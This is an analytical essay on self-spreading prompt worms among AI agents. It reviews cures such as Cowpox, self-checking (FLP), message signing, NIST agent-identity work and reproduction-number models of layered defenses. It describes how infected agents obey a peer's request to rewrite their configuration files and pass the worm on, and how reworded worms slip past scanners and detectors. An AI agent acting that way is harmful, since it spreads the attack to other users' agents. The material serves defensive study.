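Cowpox relies on the agent choosing one image at a time. The email assistants that Morris II infected also rank stored items, but an assistant that retrieves 20 emails at once could give its model both the cure and the worm.

A cure of this kind has even less chance of working against AgentWorm. The configuration file that Zhang and colleagues targeted loads regardless of what the agent is working on, so a cure cannot keep it from loading by competing with it. The cure would have to persuade the agent to edit the file, as the worm did.

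A text cure would also have to survive rewriting. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an outside service to do this. A cure that did the same would have to send users' documents to such a service, and many owners would reasonably object.

Better-protected agents might refuse the cure. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning that tells agents to reject any request to do something and pass it on, which would include a self-spreading cure. If the warning made an exception for cures, any worm could be labeled a cure. In their experiment, warned agents often persuaded a carrier to delete its worm. A defender could take the more modest approach of releasing agents that do this without asking the cleaned agent to spread anything, but the repair would then grow only as fast as the defender added agents.

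### Checking each agent before it chats

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that cures suppress the infection without restoring the agent. As a cure takes over, agents keep retrieving the same picture, so their conversations become alike. Wu and colleagues had conceded that their Cowpox agents tended to favor one or two cures, which could make conversation monotonous.

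Ma and colleagues propose Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), which spreads nothing. Each agent examines itself before chatting:

1. The agent holds practice conversations with itself, playing characters with different names and personalities. The default is four characters.
2. Software measures how much the retrieved images and the conversations vary. In a healthy agent, different characters tend to pick different images. In an infected one, they keep picking the same image.
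3. If both measures are unusually low, the software treats the agent as infected.
4. If the practice conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the infection is probably recent, and the software deletes the newest image and chat entry.
5. Otherwise, it splits the album in half and tests each half. It keeps dividing any part that looks infected until that part has no more than three images, then deletes them.

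The measure for images is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of practice chats that retrieved a particular image. Eight chats that retrieve eight different images have an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. If all eight retrieve the same image, the entropy is zero.

Ma and colleagues compared FLP with Cowpox in networks of 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. With FLP, at most 5.5% of agents were ever infected, and in most tests FLP removed every infected image before the first chat. In most tests with Cowpox, nearly all agents caught the infection at some point.

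FLP also kept conversations more varied than Cowpox did. On the main model, the variety of retrieved images over 64 rounds was 100% of the healthy level with FLP, 41% to 60% with Cowpox and 27% to 29% with no defense. The advantage was smaller on InternVL2, where FLP preserved 54% and Cowpox 18%.

Some of the published figures look wrong. Two models have identical infection rates, to two decimal places, for every defense, which suggests a copying error. In a separate detection test, the paper reports that 70% of agents were infected, but its accuracy figures fit only if 30% were. These mistakes probably don't explain the large gap between FLP and Cowpox on the main model, but they make the comparison across models less convincing.

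### What Cowpox's authors could reply

FLP arguably solves an easier problem than Cowpox. It has to run in every agent and needs access to each one's album and chat history, while Cowpox has to run in only a few agents. FLP therefore does not protect an agent whose owner won't install it.

Wu and colleagues could also dispute the claim that cures make agents alike. Ma and colleagues' own measure of how much the conversations varied in meaning averaged 0.51 for healthy agents and 0.47 to 0.58 with Cowpox. The agents may have retrieved the same few pictures but said different things about them. Wu and colleagues suggest making cures from more varied images, which might further reduce the repetition.

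FLP also has drawbacks. In a test on 1,000 agents, it removed 97.7% of the infected images but also about 19% of the harmless ones. In the detection test, it wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy agents. Diagnosis with four characters took twice as long as with one.

Ma and colleagues say that an attacker who knows about a cure could beat it by making an image that agents retrieve even more readily. Wu and colleagues tried this, but the second wave of infections was smaller. Ma and colleagues expect FLP to resist such an attacker better, because an image that spreads reliably has to make agents repeat themselves, but they didn't test this.

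This evidence suggests that FLP is the better choice for an owner who can install either defense, because preventing an infection is better than curing it 20 rounds later. The reason to use a cure is to treat the agents that FLP can't reach.

### The Welchia worm

Someone has already released a self-spreading fix on ordinary computers. In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw, removing Blaster and trying to install Microsoft's patch. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, described Welchia as an apparently misguided attempt to do good. Welchia also entered some Windows 2000 machines through another flaw that Blaster didn't use.

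As it spread, Welchia sent out a flood of pings, short messages that check whether another computer is there. *Urgent* (Pearson, 2003), an alert to university security staff, reported serious slowdowns at several universities, some of which had blocked all such traffic. *Re* (Rowe, 2003), a reply from Oakland University, said the flood had effectively stopped all traffic there, on top of the effects of a power cut. According to ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003), Welchia also severely disrupted large companies and was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

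Welchia removed Blaster, but Microsoft said the worm sometimes failed to install the patch. Most of the reported disruption came from the way Welchia spread, so it would have happened even if every repair had worked.

Cowpox should avoid that problem, because every chat in its setting already includes an image and the cure replaces it. A text cure sent in extra messages would be more like Welchia. It would use model time that owners pay for and count toward the message caps that operators set to slow the worm.

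### Consent, mistakes and forged cures

Welchia entered computers without their owners' permission. A cure for agents that no administrator controls would have the same problem, and some owners would have good reasons to refuse it, such as preserving evidence of an attack. Computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain depend heavily on whether access was authorized, so good intentions might not protect whoever released the cure. It is less clear how these laws apply to a message that an agent reads and acts on by itself.

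A defender can answer that an infected agent harms other people, and that its owner has no right to let it keep doing so. This is a good argument for blocking the agent's messages but a weaker one for changing its memory, because blocking protects everyone else without touching the owner's data.

Mistakes in a cure would spread along with it. The model that checks responses in Cowpox classified 84.7% of test responses correctly in a single pass, and false alarms made up 2.8% of the total. If four Cowpox agents each checked 64 harmless responses and wrongly flagged 2.8% of them, they would make about seven unnecessary cures. Wu and colleagues regard such errors as rare because there are few Cowpox agents. But they designed each cure to be contagious, so having few senders doesn't limit how far a bad one travels. An unneeded image cure may do little harm, but a text cure that deleted the wrong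 instruction could damage thousands of agents.

Attackers could also disguise worms as cures. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, warn that agents in a network might distribute malicious vaccines, and they propose a standard message format to make this harder. Each vaccine would carry a fingerprint of the threat it targets, a version number, an expiry time and a signature tied to the sender's hardware. The receiving agent would verify the signature before loading the vaccine.

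Before release, a simulator would test each vaccine on a collection of normal agent behavior and reject it if it blocked more than a set share, typically 1% to 5%. Shen and colleagues haven't tested the system in realistic attacks. They also leave open who is responsible when a vaccine blocks legitimate work, and they worry that heavy use of vaccines could push attackers to develop worms that evade them.

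Signing cures would stop outsiders from forging them, but an attacker who stole the signing key could send cures that every participating agent would trust. An expiry time limits how long a bad cure lasts, though one that spreads quickly could reach most of the network before it expires.

Limits on copies deal with that more directly. If each agent may pass a cure to three others and the cure stops after six hops, one release reaches at most 1,092 agents. Ten hops would allow 88,572. The defender could start with the lower limit, check the results and then release more. Software outside the model would have to keep the count, because a model might drop or change it when rewriting the message.

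Spreading a cure only to agents whose owners opt in would resolve most of the objection about consent, but it would also remove much of the reason for a self-spreading cure. Owners who opt in can usually install an ordinary update, and the neglected agents that the cure was supposed to reach would ignore it. The cure could still help agents whose owners opted in but whose software rarely checks for updates, because those agents could get it from another agent during an outbreak.

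## Whether proving a sender's identity stops a worm

A signature on a cure stops outsiders from forging it. Some people want agents to sign every message, so that each agent can check who sent it and obey only senders it knows. The objection is that an infected agent signs the worm with its own valid key, so the worm comes from a sender the receiver already trusts.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes applying existing identity standards to agents so that they are "known, trusted, and properly governed". In a reply, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the digital identity software company SpruceID argues that digital identity systems can be adapted to agents. The company also wants organizations to sign the policies that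 set out what an agent may do, so that other systems can verify them.

Neither relies on identity alone, and SpruceID recommends continuously monitoring what agents do. The two disagree mostly about how much weight an agent should give a verified name when deciding whether to follow a request.

### What a signature proves

Each agent has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, software condenses the text into a short fingerprint called a hash, then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver's software checks the signature against the text and the sender's public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even a comma.

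A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed this exact text. A separate record, such as a certificate, has to show which agent the key belongs to. The signature can't prove that the sender wrote the text freely, because the signing software signs whatever the model sends. It also can't prove that the text is safe to obey.

SpruceID compares prompt injection to a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a face scanner. The scanner is genuine but someone has fooled it, and the same is true of an infected agent.

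### One worm with two valid signatures

Zhang and colleagues published a log of AgentWorm spreading by direct message among three agents named Alice, Bob and Carol. The log doesn't include signatures, but it is easy to add them:

| Event | What a signature check would show |
|---|---|
| Alice, already infected, welcomes Bob and asks it to add some setup steps to its configuration file | Alice's key signed this exact text |
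| Bob makes the change | Nothing, because Bob is editing its own file |
| Carol joins the channel, and Bob's new instructions make it send Carol the same request | Bob's key signed this exact text |

Bob's message went out less than two minutes after Alice's. Carol took the request to be legitimate, and the cycle began again. If the messages had been signed, both signatures would have been valid, and the attacker wouldn't have needed a key. Rewording the worm would break Alice's signature, but that wouldn't matter because Bob would sign the new wording as its own.

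Bob's recorded reasoning was that it needed to make the change because Alice had requested it. A signature would only have confirmed that the request came from Alice.

Reliably identifying a message's sender does little by itself to stop a worm, as Lee and Tiwari found with their sender tags. The tags were already accurate, so signing them to make them harder to forge probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

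### What gateway authentication left open

OpenClaw owners can require authentication at an agent's gateway to control who can call the agent. Zhang and colleagues looked for this setting in configuration files that people had published on GitHub. It was on in 29 of 36 backups of configurations that people had run, and in 2 of 14 active deployments. The sandbox, which had stopped AgentWorm, was not enabled in any of the 50 files.

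Zhang and colleagues conclude that gateway authentication offers no protection against the worm, because the worm acts inside a session that has already passed the check. They infer this from OpenClaw's design and didn't run trials with authentication on and off. The argument is convincing for the three routes they tested, since chat messages, web pages and skills all reach an agent through its ordinary work. Owners who used authentication still had a good reason to, because it keeps strangers from calling the agent directly.

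They also recommend that publishers sign the skills they offer on OpenClaw's marketplace, alongside code checks and sandboxing. A publisher's signature would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's skill. But in the AgentWorm attack, the attacker publishes the malicious skill and could sign it too. The signature would be more useful after an attack, when the marketplace could remove everything the same publisher had signed.

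### Where identity helps

Signatures stop impersonation, which matters because a worm spreads better when it seems to come from a coordinator. If the real coordinator signs its orders, the receiver's software can discard any that lack the right signature. An attacker then has to infect the coordinator rather than impersonate it.

An owner can also list the agents allowed to message their own, and signatures make that list enforceable. In the AgentWorm attack, the attacker could be any ordinary participant in a channel, and a list would block that participant's direct messages. It would also limit an infected agent to the receivers that had listed it, but that may still be too many. If ten colleagues' agents accept an infected agent's messages, a worm that spreads at AgentWorm's average rate of 73% would infect about seven of them.

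After an outbreak, signatures help investigators trace the worm backward. Carol's copy of the worm has Bob's signature, and Bob's inbox contains the message from Alice. But Bob may have read dozens of messages that day, and the signatures don't show which one made it send the worm. To find out, investigators need a record of what went into each message. Bernstein, a program that runs agents, sends a signed history along with any work it delegates. The receiver adds its own part to the history and marks where the work passed from one organization to another, so an auditor can follow the work across both.

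Signatures also let an operator cut off one infected agent by revoking its key, without closing the channel to the others. If the agent reaches two new agents an hour and infects 73% of them, it infects one about every 40 minutes on average. Receivers that update their list of revoked keys once an hour could still accept its messages for longer than that, even if the operator revoked the key immediately. Revocation also doesn't remove the worm from the agent's files, and any agent it has already infected has a valid key of its own.

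Operators can revoke one agent's access separately only if that agent has its own credentials. Revoking a credential it shares with its user would also lock out the user. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that in August 2026 NIST warned against giving agents their users' credentials, because doing so makes it hard to tell who acted. NIST advised giving short-lived agents short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible. A credential that expires after an hour would cut off an infected agent without anyone revoking it, unless the system renews the credential without checking the agent.

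In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. These would help against a payload that steals keys, but an infected agent can spread a worm using the credentials it already has.

### Signing where each passage came from

Bob's signature covers everything in Bob's message, including text that originated with someone else. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes signing each passage in a prompt separately:

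1. Software puts markers around the passage, forming a "fence", and adds a description. The description says whether the text is instructions, content or data, and rates it as trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also record the source and time.
2. The software signs the passage and description together. In symbols, the signature is σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M)), where C is the passage, M the description, H the hash function and SK the private key.
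3. A separate program checks every signature before the prompt reaches the model. If one fails, it rejects the whole prompt.
4. Instructions at the start of the prompt tell the model to obey only trusted passages.

Peh tested this on two models that scored restaurant reviews. Half the reviews contained a planted command to give a particular score. Without fences, the command worked in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With fences and the added instructions, the command never worked. Making and checking the signatures took about two milliseconds per request.

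Signatures may have contributed nothing to that improvement. Peh didn't test the same labels and instructions without signatures, and the commands in these trials didn't try to forge a label. Signatures did matter in a separate test, where Peh planted a fake trusted passage inside a review and the checking program rejected the prompt. Peh tried this only once, but the result follows from how signatures work, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. Peh excludes stolen keys from the analysis and didn't test a worm.

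The scheme could still improve on Bob's signature. Suppose Alice first caught the worm from a web page. If the passage kept its original label, Carol's software would receive a message from Bob with the passage marked as untrusted text from the web, so Bob's signature would no longer make the worm seem trustworthy.

This also changes what a verified sender can ask for. Peh suggests rating content from authenticated users as only partially trusted, and the models in the tests were instructed to obey nothing rated below trusted. Under those rules, Carol wouldn't obey Bob even if Bob were uninfected. That would stop the worm but also prevent ordinary delegation between peers. Treating every peer's message as data in multi-CaMeL has the same drawback.

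Keeping the original label is harder when agents save and rewrite text. Peh describes adding the fence either when text first arrives or later, when software assembles the prompt. Adding it on arrival is much safer for an agent with persistent memory. Peh lists verified configuration data among the trusted sources, so software that labels text late and assumes its configuration file is clean would sign a worm stored there as trusted. Even an early label covers only the exact words the software signed. If Bob paraphrases the worm, the software has to label the new text based on what Bob had read, as taint tracking does.

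Mistakenly signing a worm as trusted could be worse than having no signature, because exact copies will then pass the check wherever receivers accept that key. Peh recommends using separate keys for different levels of trust and replacing service keys every 30 to 90 days. Separate keys would limit the damage, but routine replacement is too slow for a worm that spreads in minutes, so the operator would have to revoke the key.

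The agent must also have no access to the signing program, because AgentWorm's hosts can run shell commands and a worm that could use the signing key could label itself. Even with the key secure, the model can ignore the labels. For a firmer guarantee, an operator could combine the signed labels with software that blocks actions based on untrusted text, as FIDES does. The signatures would then let one organization's software detect altered labels on text from another. The two organizations would still have to agree on whose ratings to accept, which Peh leaves to future work.

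### Signed agent cards in A2A

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol gives agents from different organizations a common way to find and contact each other. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The protocol reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes adoption as early but accelerating.

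An A2A agent publishes a card listing its address, abilities and login requirements, which other agents read before contacting it. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that anyone who could alter the card could redirect messages to a different computer or remove a login requirement. A signature prevents this if the agent reading the card checks the signature against a key it already trusts.

According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their agent cards, and readers should verify any signature they find. Operators must also decide which signers to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which documents a tool for checking cards, treats unsigned cards as acceptable. A reader that accepts unsigned cards gets little protection from signatures, because an attacker who can replace a card can leave the replacement unsigned. The tool also looks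 for cards signed with a test key whose private half is public, because anyone could use that key to forge a card.

A signed card would help against an impostor, but it wouldn't reveal an infection. An infected agent can keep the same address, abilities and login requirements, so its card remains valid. The signature also doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later.

### NIST's work on agent identity

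In a concept paper, NIST asks for advice on issuing and revoking agents' keys, and on limiting the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The proposed topics include tracking where prompts and data came from, so that software can take their origin into account when determining what an agent may do. Such tracking is closer to signing each passage than to checking only the last sender.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. Booth (2026) published the next step, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on October 27. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Each agent gets minimal, temporary access that an operator can revoke, and it can't alter the record of its actions.

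The principles also cover the weakness that a worm exploits. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing authority it legitimately has, and Bob fits that description. Biometric Update reports that NIST addresses this problem by combining several principles, including least privilege, clear rules on delegation, and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgment. An operator who adopted only the identity checks would leave out the parts most likely to stop Bob.

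NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, but the work is at an early stage. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for November 10, Galluzzo (2026) described the demonstration project as planned. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as soliciting comments. The principles cover consumers as well as companies, but the concept paper left outside agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase. A company following that phase would therefore still need its own rules for messages from strangers' agents.

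## Whether layered defenses can bring the reproduction number below one

NIST combines several principles against the confused deputy because none of them is enough alone. Much of the advice on prompt worms also combines measures, such as warning the agents, capping their messages, running a detector and cleaning up quickly. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a widespread infection, and that only a control that breaks the worm's persistence, such as a sandbox, can reliably contain it. Their own formulas imply that combined defenses are slightly more promising than this conclusion suggests.

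### Three factors

If any agent is equally likely to meet any other, the reproduction number is

R = contacts per cycle × chance of transmission × cycles before cleaning

A cycle is one round of contacts between agents. Each defense lowers at least one factor:

| Factor | Defenses that lower it |
|---|---|
| Contacts per cycle | Message caps, limits on readers, circuit breakers |
| Chance of transmission | Warnings, training, taint tracking, approval, detectors that block messages |
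| Cycles before cleaning | Sandboxes, restored memory, quarantine, cure content |

Quarantine is in the last row because it ends an agent's infectious period, even if the worm is still in its files.

Halving any factor halves R. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that an increase in audience size can therefore cancel a proportional increase in resistance. Making a model ten times harder to infect gains nothing if each message then reaches ten times as many agents. A defense that breaks the cycle is attractive because it reduces one factor to zero, which makes R zero whatever the other factors are.

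### AgentWorm among 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each with five contacts per cycle. Because a cleaned agent can catch the worm again immediately, the infection settles at a level where agents are infected as fast as they are cleaned.

If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, that level is 95% to 97% of all agents, depending on the model. If they clean half, it is 37% for Kimi-K2.5 and 58% for Minimax-M2.5. The projection doesn't define the length of a cycle in hours, so cleaning half the infected agents per cycle could be easy or impossible.

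The paper's "R0" of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 (five contacts times a success rate of 0.84) covers only a single cycle. Over the whole time an agent stays infected, with 5% cleaning, the paper's figures are 21 to 32. (Those figures use continuous rates. Counting cycle by cycle gives 38 to 80, but both versions cross one at the same point.)

Confusing the infection rate per cycle with the reproduction number could make a weak defense look adequate. A defense that cut the rate from 4.2 to 0.9 infections per cycle would seem to have ended the outbreak. But if only 5% of infected agents are cleaned each cycle, an infected agent has about 19 cycles on average to spread the worm and would infect about 17 others.

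### The threshold for AgentWorm

The paper's formulas also show how good a defense has to be. Let k be the contacts per cycle, p the success rate and γ the share of infected agents that operators clean per cycle. The infection grows at a rate of ln(1 + kp) and cleaning removes it at a rate of −ln(1 − γ), so the outbreak shrinks when

ln(1 + kp) < −ln(1 − γ)

Removing the logarithms gives 1 + kp < 1/(1 − γ), and subtracting one from both sides gives

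kp < γ/(1 − γ)

This is the same as multiplying the three factors, with (1 − γ)/γ as the average number of cycles before cleaning.

| Cleaned per cycle | kp must be below | Success rate must be below, with five contacts | With two contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.05% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 3 | 60% | Any rate |

With 5% cleaning and five contacts, almost no defense that relies on the model's judgement could bring the reproduction number below one. Cleaning makes the most difference, and at AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, cleaning about 76% of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak without any other defense. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about the two cleaning rates they plotted for five contacts, but their general claim about cleaning is too strong.

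Under the strictest written rules, which left a success rate of 37%, the outcome still depends heavily on the other factors. With half the infected agents cleaned per cycle and five contacts, kp is 1.85 and the worm persists, although the infected share settles at about 34% instead of 52%. Cutting contacts to two lowers kp to 0.74, and the worm dies out. Even with two contacts, the two weaker sets of rules narrowly fail to stop it, with kp at 1.1 and 1.06.

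The 37% is an average over three routes, and an attacker can choose the most effective one. Even under the strictest rules, attacks through skills succeeded 50% of the time. With two contacts, kp is then exactly 1, so a worm that spreads only through skills would hold steady instead of dying out.

### Why blocking the payload doesn't count

All these success rates count only cases where the worm persists, runs its payload and spreads, so they can't show whether it still spreads when a defense blocks only the payload. For shell limits, using them would give a kp of zero and predict no outbreak, but the 70% rate of spread gives a kp of 3.5 with five contacts. If half the infected agents were cleaned each cycle, about 54% of agents would be silent carriers with the limits in place, compared with about 56% infected without them.

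This problem also affects the projection, but less. Using the rates for spread instead of overall success raises the projected range with 50% cleaning from 37–58% to about 48–60%.

The calculation for the written rules may also underestimate spread, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the rate of spread separately for agents with those rules. Without rules, the rate of spread was 11 percentage points higher than the overall success rate. If the gap were the same with rules, kp with two contacts would be 0.96 instead of 0.74, just below the threshold of one.

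### When an infectious image dies out

Gu and colleagues derived a similar condition for their network of chatting agents. Only questioners pass on images, so an infected agent gets a chance to spread the infectious one in half the rounds on average. If β is the chance of infection in such a chat and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round, the infection dies out when

β ≤ 2γ

If β is 0.8, at least 40% of infected agents must recover in each round for the infection to die out. If only 10% recover, the share of agents infected with the image eventually levels off at 75%.

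A smaller album should speed recovery, because it drops the infectious image sooner. Reducing albums from ten images to two lowered the share of agents showing harmful behavior in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%, but the share still passed 90% by about round 24. Flipping, resizing or compressing the images also failed to stop the outbreak once the researchers had designed the attack to withstand those changes.

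The model separates harm from spread by using a third number, α, for the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully. α doesn't appear in the condition. In three attacks that seemed to fail, α dropped while β stayed high, so the image was still spreading among agents that showed few symptoms. A defender who counted only harmful outputs might have thought the outbreak was over.

### Parameters without measurements

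Shen and colleagues proposed equations in June 2026 that would add vaccines to this kind of calculation. Their Agent-Native Immune System has six parameters:

- how readily a virus spreads
- how fast infected agents recover
- how fast recovered agents lose their resistance
- how well vaccines block infection
- how fast the system produces vaccines
- how fast vaccines wear off

Shen and colleagues measured none of these quantities, and their equations need correcting before anyone fits numbers to them. Agents whose vaccines wear off disappear from the model instead of becoming susceptible again. Vaccine production adds protected agents without taking them from any other group. Vaccine efficacy is defined as the chance that a vaccinated agent blocks an infection, but in the equations vaccinated agents never become infected.

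Their idea that recovered agents resist infection for a while is still useful, and the AgentWorm projection leaves it out. An operator might produce that resistance by adding a warning or a file lock during cleaning. Even temporary resistance would lower the share of agents infected at any time.

### Four imperfect defenses together

Nobody has tested a full set of layers against a prompt worm, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. This one starts with the 65% success rate from the AgentWorm defense trials, five contacts and 5% cleaning, then adds one defense at a time:

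| Defense added | Contacts | Chance of transmission | Cycles before cleaning | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.65 | 19 | 62 |
| Limit of two contacts | 2 | 0.65 | 19 | 25 |
| Strictest written rules | 2 | 0.37 | 19 | 14 |
| Cleaning raised to 25% | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Detector that stops 58% of worm messages | 2 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.93 |

The 58% is the guardrail's detection rate on Xiao's rewritten instructions, and the calculation assumes that every alarm stops a message.

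On these numbers, four defenses that each fail alone would together end the outbreak, but removing any one of them would put R back above one. Even with all four in place, an R of 0.93 allows a fair amount of damage. Each infection that enters the network leads to about 15 in total, counting the original, so a malicious skill that initially infected 100 agents would end up infecting about 1,500.

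### Defenses that fail on the same messages

The last row assumes that the rules and the detector fail independently. The rules let through about 57% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the detector lets through 42%, so 24% (0.57 × 0.42) get past both.

If every message that gets past the detector also gets past the rules, 42% get through and R is 1.64, the same as with the detector alone. If the two defenses miss entirely different messages, almost nothing gets through. R could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 1.64, and testing each defense separately wouldn't show where in that range it falls.

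A second model used as a check is particularly likely to share the first model's failures. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both made a mistake, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The comparison didn't test worms, but it is a reason to prefer a checker that works differently, such as a fixed rule about recipients.

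Defenses can also work better together than multiplying their separate effects would predict, as Lee and Tiwari's sender tags did when combined with repeated user instructions. In the AgentWorm trials, adding shell limits to the sandbox made no measurable difference because the sandbox had already reduced every metric to zero.

Repeated attempts by one worm aren't independent either. The first attempt on GLM-5 succeeded in 48% of trials. Three independent attempts at that rate would have infected 86% of agents, but the three actual attempts infected only 56%. Some combinations of route and payload probably don't work on that model, however often they are repeated. An agent that resists the first attempt is therefore less likely to be infected by later ones than independence would predict. Agents infected on the first attempt will probably be infected again if they are exposed after cleaning,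 unless someone changes their defenses.

### Who meets whom

The AgentWorm projection assumes even mixing, so each infected agent keeps meeting new agents. But many real agents deal with the same few partners. An agent with five fixed contacts can infect at most five others until someone cleans one of them, far fewer than the 21 to 32 in the projection. Hubs increase spread because they have many contacts, and the network threshold accounts for them.

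*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the reproduction number among assistants whose users share files. In the larger simulations, each assistant infected early passed the virus to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The number fell below one as uninfected assistants ran out. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps.

Limited exposure held the attack back more than the assistants' resistance did. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the attack's goal 69% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read carried the attack, depending on the model. Infected assistants often failed to copy the attack into what they wrote.

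With a reproduction number of 1.3 to 2.1, defenses would need to prevent only about 23% to 52% of infections, which a few imperfect layers could achieve. That is far more encouraging than the AgentWorm projection. But the simulations lasted at most 60 time steps, and a longer run would give each infected assistant more time to spread the attack.

Cleaning may also help less in this setting, because infected files can reinfect an assistant after a memory reset. Some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because an old file was still in use. For such a worm, the number of cycles before cleaning has to include those that pass until someone cleans or withdraws the file.

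### Worms that change

The chance of transmission is also not fixed, because attackers can raise it by continuing to search for better wording. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 4,002 development jobs to find an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. In test workflows, that attack got past the first generation of infected assistants 57% of the time. Work on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of attacks were getting that far. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage, so Grok's low figure may reflect a smaller search.

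Results for ordinary prompt injection suggest how much adaptive attacks could raise transmission. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports success rates of 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro in a standard benchmark and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro with adaptive attacks. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ. But if adaptation tripled the chance of transmission, R in the four-defense example would rise from 0.93 to about 2.8.

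Caps on contacts and scheduled restores from a clean copy should withstand an adapting worm better than warnings or detectors, because they don't depend on what the worm's text looks like. The adaptive computer worm built by Guan and colleagues is a useful comparison, though it isn't a prompt worm. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a deliberately vulnerable network. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), dividing up the network, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching them would still cut off its routes.

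### Building the layers around a sandbox

A sandbox also works regardless of the worm's wording, but it protects only the agents that run in one. Without added controls, AgentWorm spread in 76% of the defense trials. At that rate, an infected agent that contacts five others per cycle would cause 3.8 new infections per cycle. For the outbreak to die out, about 74% of agents would need a sandbox if operators clean half the infected agents each cycle, and about 99% would need one if operators clean only 5%.

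Weaker defenses can reduce that requirement. If the agents without a sandbox followed the strictest written rules, and those rules reduced spread by the same proportion as they reduced overall success, 54% sandbox coverage would be enough with cleaning at 50%.

Even full coverage may not be enough on its own, since a sandboxed agent might still pass on the worm before its session ends. If it reached two other agents in that time and had a 76% chance of infecting each, R would be about 1.5. Operators could prevent this by restarting agents more often or capping how many others an agent can contact in one session.

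## How far the published tests can be relied on

The success rates used to calculate the reproduction number come from laboratory trials, and researchers disagree about how well the protection measured there would hold up elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues believe the contest with worms like theirs currently "heavily favours the defensive side", because a defender could counter a new worm by slightly adjusting the warning. Zhang and colleagues found even the strictest published rules unreliable, and they think the arms race between persuasive attacks and defenses that judge meaning is unsettled.

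Researchers have tested these defenses against self-replicating prompts or images:

| Defense | Test system | Agents | What counted as infection | Spread, before → after | Cost to useful work | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning paragraph, Papadopoulos and colleagues | Chain of short meetings | 2 per meeting | Files held the worm and orders to pass it on | About half of meetings → none | Not measured | Yes, on one model |
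| Sender tags, Lee and Tiwari | Agents working in sequence | Small team | Last agent delivered the attacker's content | 5% lower with tags alone, none with tags and marking | No figure | Yes, by hand |
| Safety instructions, Peigné and colleagues | Simulated chemistry laboratory | 7 | Robot caused an explosion | 23% → 12–13% of runs | Harmless requests accepted: 87% → 52–61% | No |
| False memories, Peigné and colleagues | Simulated chemistry laboratory | 7 | Robot caused an explosion | 23% → 10–17% of runs | Harmless requests accepted: 87% → 88% | No |
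| Written rules, Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 1 carrier, 1 target | Worm persisted, ran and spread | 65% → 37–55% | Not measured | No |
| Shell limits, Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 1 carrier, 1 target | Target's reply contained the worm | 76% → 70% | Not measured | No |
| Sandbox, Zhang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 1 carrier, 1 target | Target's reply contained the worm | 76% → 0% | Agent loses saved changes | No |
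| Skill scanner, Zhang and colleagues | Hermes Agent | 1 target | Worm persisted, ran and spread | Original worm blocked, adapted worm 57% | Not measured | Yes |
| Removing permissions, Zha and Wang | One agent framework | No figure | Worm persisted or spread | Both stopped, with no rates | Agent can do little | No |
| RTW-A, Zha and Wang | One agent framework | No figure | Worm completed its attack chain | All blocked, with no rates | Basic tasks worked, with no score | No |
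| Virtual Donkey, Cohen and colleagues | Email assistants | Single replies | Draft copied the worm | Caught 94–100% of worms, 58% of Xiao's rewritten instructions | Flagged 1–12% of harmless drafts | Xiao reworded the text |
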